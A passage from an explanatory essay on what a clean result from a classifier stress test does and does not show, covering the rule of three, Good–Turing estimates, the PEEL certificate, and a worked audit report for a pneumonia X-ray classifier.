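Given that heading, a language model can list examples, as it did with the dog sleds. If a tester asks what marks hospitals leave on X-rays, the answer may well include metal tokens. The people who collected the images and run the scanners can name marks that nobody has written about.

After a developer fixes the shortcut, the tester should repeat the old tests as well as the new one. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on composite pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a fire hydrant, usually matched the type of car. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by 11 points when only the object was unusual and by 15 points when only the background was. One correction method, which balanced the training data by object, eliminated the first drop but increased the second to 60 points, which a tester who checked only the newly listed attribute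 would have missed.

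## Stating what a clean result shows

Suppose the tester repeats the old tests along with the new ones, and the model passes them all. Surgeons face a similar problem when they report a series of operations without a single death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that a complication absent from such a series can still happen to a later patient. They recommended estimating its highest plausible rate with a formula that statisticians call the rule of three.

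If a failure has probability p in each of n random draws, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule finds the value of p at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If n random draws contain no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues give this formula for n above 30.

Suppose a tester draws 1,230 of the 18,720 minivan subgroups at random, and the classifier passes on every one. The bound is 3 / 1,230, or 0.24 per cent of the listed subgroups, so about 45 of them could still fail. (Metzen and colleagues chose their 1,230 subgroups to cover every three-way combination, so the rule wouldn't have applied to their test even if it had found nothing.)

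This bound assumes that the test detects every failing subgroup it draws, but low render rates can make it miss some. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.49 per cent, or about 91 subgroups.

The percentage is also a share of the subgroups on the list, regardless of how common each one is. A huge purple minivan on a beach counts as much as a black one on a street, so 45 failing subgroups could account for many of the minivans in use or for almost none.

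The rule covers only the attributes on the list. None of the 18,720 prompts mentions a copyright tag, so the tester would still calculate a bound of 0.24 per cent if the classifier relied on one. Drawing ten times as many subgroups from the same list would lower the bound to 0.024 per cent, but the prompts still wouldn't test for copyright tags.

### How many new ideas the proposer has left

A tester who asks a language model for attributes can at least estimate whether it has run out of ideas. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, needs only counts:

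chance that the next proposal is new ≈ attributes proposed exactly once / all proposals

If a language model makes 200 proposals and 30 attributes occur only once, about 15 per cent (30/200) of further proposals would be new. A proposal picked at random from the 200 is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the 30, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The 201st proposal is compared with 200 others instead of 199, so its chance of being new is nearly the same.

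*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to another program to make it crash. In a run against an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 of the paths it had found through the code had come up only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. No input had yet crashed the library, so a crash would also have been something new, and its probability could be no higher than that. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

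In a footnote, Böhme adds that such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. A similar restriction applies to proposed attributes. The 15 per cent measures how far the tester has exhausted the attributes the proposer can suggest. The tester calculates it from the list of proposals alone, without running the tested model, so it would be the same whether the model had no shortcuts or fifty.

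If a language model repeated the same ten attributes 20 times each, the estimate would be 0 per cent, yet metal tokens could still be missing from all 200 proposals. A tester could also lower the estimate by making the language model's output less random, but this would probably make the list worse.

The estimate still helps a tester decide when to stop asking. A related formula, which Böhme also uses, estimates how many more attributes the same proposer would eventually name. If 10 attributes had occurred exactly twice, it would give roughly 30² / (2 × 10) = 45 more attributes, so a tester who stopped at 200 proposals would miss many of this proposer's ideas.

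Both numbers depend on what counts as the same attribute. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good–Turing estimates to study the conditions that deployed models encounter, notes that someone must first define those conditions. A tester might treat "snow", "snowy ground" and "winter scene" as one attribute or as three. Merging 15 of the 30 rare attributes into more common ones would halve the estimate to 7.5 per cent, so the tester should write down the merging rule before counting.

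### Counting failures in use

Good–Turing estimates are more informative about a model when the draws come from its actual use. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who watches an AI agent at work and wants to know how likely the next session is to show a new kind of failure. Nobody has to propose the failures in advance, but a person or an automated system must recognise them when they happen.

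A tester who recalculates an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every batch of a stress test, and stops as soon as it looks good, gets many chances at a lucky result. Li and colleagues' bound has a 95 per cent chance of holding throughout the test, so the tester can safely stop at any time. In a trial on records of coding sessions, with accurate failure labels, the bound took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10 per cent.

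This guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a synthetic test. The method allows test cases to differ from real use, but the tester must know how much more common each case is in use than in the test, and that ratio must stay below a fixed limit. Nobody knows these ratios for generated X-rays. If real scans sometimes contain a metal token and the generator never draws one, the ratio for those scans is infinite.

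### A certificate for a list of edits

None of these calculations limits how often the tested model will be wrong on altered images. *Peel, Don't Whack* offers a certificate that does. It accompanies PEEL, a procedure that finds shortcuts by editing images and then retrains the model to ignore them, but the certificate works for any classifier:

error on edited images ≤ e + ε₁ + (c + ε₂) / (1 − b)

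The terms are:

- e, the model's error rate on labelled images without edits
- c, the share of accepted edits that change the model's answer
- b, an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that are bad, meaning that they change the correct label
- ε₁ and ε₂, allowances for chance in the measurements of e and c

With several types of edit, the tester uses the type for which the last fraction is largest.

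The reasoning is short. A model can get a valid edited image wrong only if it was already wrong about the original or if the edit changed its answer, so the two rates add up to an upper limit. The division by 1 − b corrects for bad edits. Suppose 5 of 100 accepted edits are bad and the model changes its answer on one image. In the worst case that image is among the 95 valid edits, which makes the rate 1/95 instead of 1/100. (The paper discloses that AI tools helped to develop the theory and draft the proofs, but this proof is simple enough to check by hand.)

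Suppose a tester has 2,000 labelled images and 2,000 accepted edits of each of two types, such as changing the background and adding a watermark. People check 100 accepted edits of each type and find none bad. The model is wrong on 2 per cent of the original images, and each type of edit changes 1 per cent of its answers.

The certificate should hold with 95 per cent confidence, which leaves a 5 per cent risk of error. Dividing this risk equally among e, c and b gives each a share of 1/60. The shares for c and b are then split equally between the two types of edit, so c and b each have a risk of 1/120 per type of edit. For a risk r and n images, the allowance for chance is √(ln(1/r) / 2n).

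| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | measured | 2.00% |
| ε₁ | √(ln 60 / 4,000) | 3.20% |
| c | measured | 1.00% |
| ε₂ | √(ln 120 / 4,000) | 3.46% |
| b | 1 − (1/120)^(1/100) | 4.67% |

The bound is therefore

2% + 3.20% + (1% + 3.46%) / (1 − 0.0467) ≈ 9.9%

The measured rates contribute only 3 points, and most of the rest is an allowance for chance. The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the example.

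| Change to the example | Bound |
|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| 5 of the 100 checked edits of each type are bad | 10.3% |
| 1,000 checked edits of each type, none bad | 9.7% |
| 20 types of edit instead of 2 | 10.8% |
| 20,000 labelled images and 20,000 accepted edits of each type | 5.2% |

The bound depends far more on the number of images than on the number of edit types. Testing 20 types instead of 2 raises it by less than a point, so there is little statistical reason to keep the list short, although each type needs its own 2,000 accepted edits.

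### What the certificate assumes and leaves out

The tester must choose the model and the list of edits first, then use images that were not used to make either choice. A sample can include only one edited version of each original image, and the people who check the edits must make no mistakes.

The hardest condition to meet is that the originals behind the valid accepted edits be a fair sample of all originals. In an extreme example from *Peel, Don't Whack*, the validator accepts edits only of images that the model already gets wrong, and the edits never change the model's answer. The model is wrong on every accepted edit, but the certificate gives a bound close to the model's ordinary error rate. A validator that mostly rejects edits of difficult scans could cause the opposite problem by leaving out the images the model is most likely to get wrong.

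The certificate also means little without the render rate, because it doesn't require an edit to change anything. If an editor returned every image untouched, no answers would change, no edits would be bad, and the bound in the example would fall to 8.8 per cent. Edits often failed in PEEL's own experiments, where only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted background edits switched the background to the other type.

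Even with perfect edits, the bound limits only the average error rate. If 5 per cent of the edited pictures put a cow on a street, the model could be wrong about all of them and still have an overall error rate below 9.9 per cent. The certificate also covers single edits, not combinations, so it wouldn't cover a failure like the small orange minivan. Nor does it cover shortcuts outside the list of edits, so a certificate for backgrounds and watermarks places no limit on errors due to metal tokens.

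### Why the data can't settle the question

A more thorough analysis of the training data can't close this last gap. For this, *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022). The proof concerns which features are stable, meaning their relationship with the label stays the same everywhere.

In their example, two features each predict a yes/no label, and the data come in equal parts from two sources. The features can stand for the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The table shows how often each one matches the label under two different explanations of the data:

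| Explanation | Shape, source 1 | Shape, source 2 | Colour, source 1 | Colour, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In data mixed from the two sources, shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time and colour 85 per cent, whichever explanation is true. Each combination also occurs at the same rate under either explanation. Both features match in 63.75 per cent of cases, only shape in 11.25 per cent, only colour in 21.25 per cent and neither in 3.75 per cent. A classifier that relies on colour has learned a shortcut under the first explanation and the right rule under the second, and nothing in the mixed data shows which explanation is true.

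Lin and colleagues built both versions with pictures of digits, then tested several training methods on new pictures in which the unstable feature was usually misleading. EIIL, a method designed to infer different sources from the mixed data, reached 67 per cent accuracy when shape was stable but only 18 per cent when colour was. IRM, which was given the source of each picture, reached 66 and 85 per cent respectively. EIIL worked in the first case only because its built-in assumptions happened to suit the data.

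*Peel, Don't Whack* gives a simpler version of the argument. On pictures where shape and colour point to different labels, the right answer if shape is stable is the wrong answer if colour is stable. Any classifier's accuracies on these pictures under the two explanations therefore add up to 100 per cent, so a classifier that scores 90 per cent under one scores 10 per cent under the other.

It seems obvious that a metal token in an X-ray shouldn't affect a pneumonia diagnosis, because people come to the scans already knowing that these tokens don't cause pneumonia. A stress test relies on the same kind of knowledge whenever someone decides that an edit should leave the correct label unchanged.

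The proof means that a tester can't extend a clean result to unlisted features just by studying more of the same data. The tester may still be able to find shortcuts with other information. Knowing the source of each picture was enough in the experiment, and Lin and colleagues show that records such as the time or place of collection can also be enough under certain conditions.

### A model report

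A good report therefore tells readers what the tester tried and how well the test worked. In an invented audit of a pneumonia classifier, the tester lists 40 attributes and makes 1,000 edited scans for each. The tester decides in advance that an attribute counts as a shortcut if editing it changes more than 3 per cent of the answers. People measure the render rate on 200 edits per attribute before the validator rejects any. Here are five of the 40 attributes:

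| Attribute | Who proposed it | Render rate | Rejected by the validator | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token | Radiographer | 100% (pasted in) | 100 of 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Writing at the edge | Radiographer | 94% | 151 of 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Exposure | Language model | 98% | 117 of 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Pacemaker | Tester | 90% | 185 of 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Chest drain | Language model | 14% | 831 of 1,000 | Not tested |

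The chest drain counts as not tested because many of the 169 accepted scans probably contain no drain.

The rest of the report covers the test as a whole:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposals | The language model made 200 proposals. Thirty attributes occurred once, so about 15% of further proposals would be new. |
| Default distribution | Of 1,000 scans generated from the prompt "a chest X-ray", 4 showed electrode leads and none showed a metal token (95% interval: 0 to 0.4%). |
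| Planted shortcuts | Colleagues who hadn't seen the attribute list planted 20 shortcuts, each in a separate model. The test found 12 (95% interval: 36 to 81%). Fourteen of the 20 were on the list, including all 12 that it found. |
| Not tested | Six attributes with low render rates, including chest drains; combinations of attributes; scans from other hospitals. |

The planted shortcuts show how often the test finds a shortcut that is really there, which helps readers judge how much a clean result should change their minds. Suppose a reader thought beforehand that there was a 50 per cent chance that the classifier had a shortcut. Suppose also that the test finds 60 per cent of real shortcuts, as it did with the planted ones, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the classifier has a shortcut is

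0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If the test found only 14 per cent of shortcuts, the chance would be 46 per cent, and the reader would have learned almost nothing. Even 29 per cent is probably too low, because colleagues can plant only shortcuts they have thought of, and those are likely to be easier to find than shortcuts nobody has thought of.

A weak summary of this audit would be:

> We tested the classifier on 40,000 synthetic scans and found no shortcuts.

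A sound one takes a few more sentences:

> We edited 34 attributes one at a time, and none changed more than 1.1 per cent of the classifier's answers on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data. We could not test six others, including chest drains, because the generator rarely drew them. The same test found 12 of 20 planted shortcuts, but none of the six that were missing from its list. We did not test combinations of attributes or scans from other hospitals.

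A hospital that treats many patients with chest drains can see from the second version that it needs another test before using the classifier. The first version gives it no reason to run one, and the figure of 40,000 scans makes the testing sound thorough.
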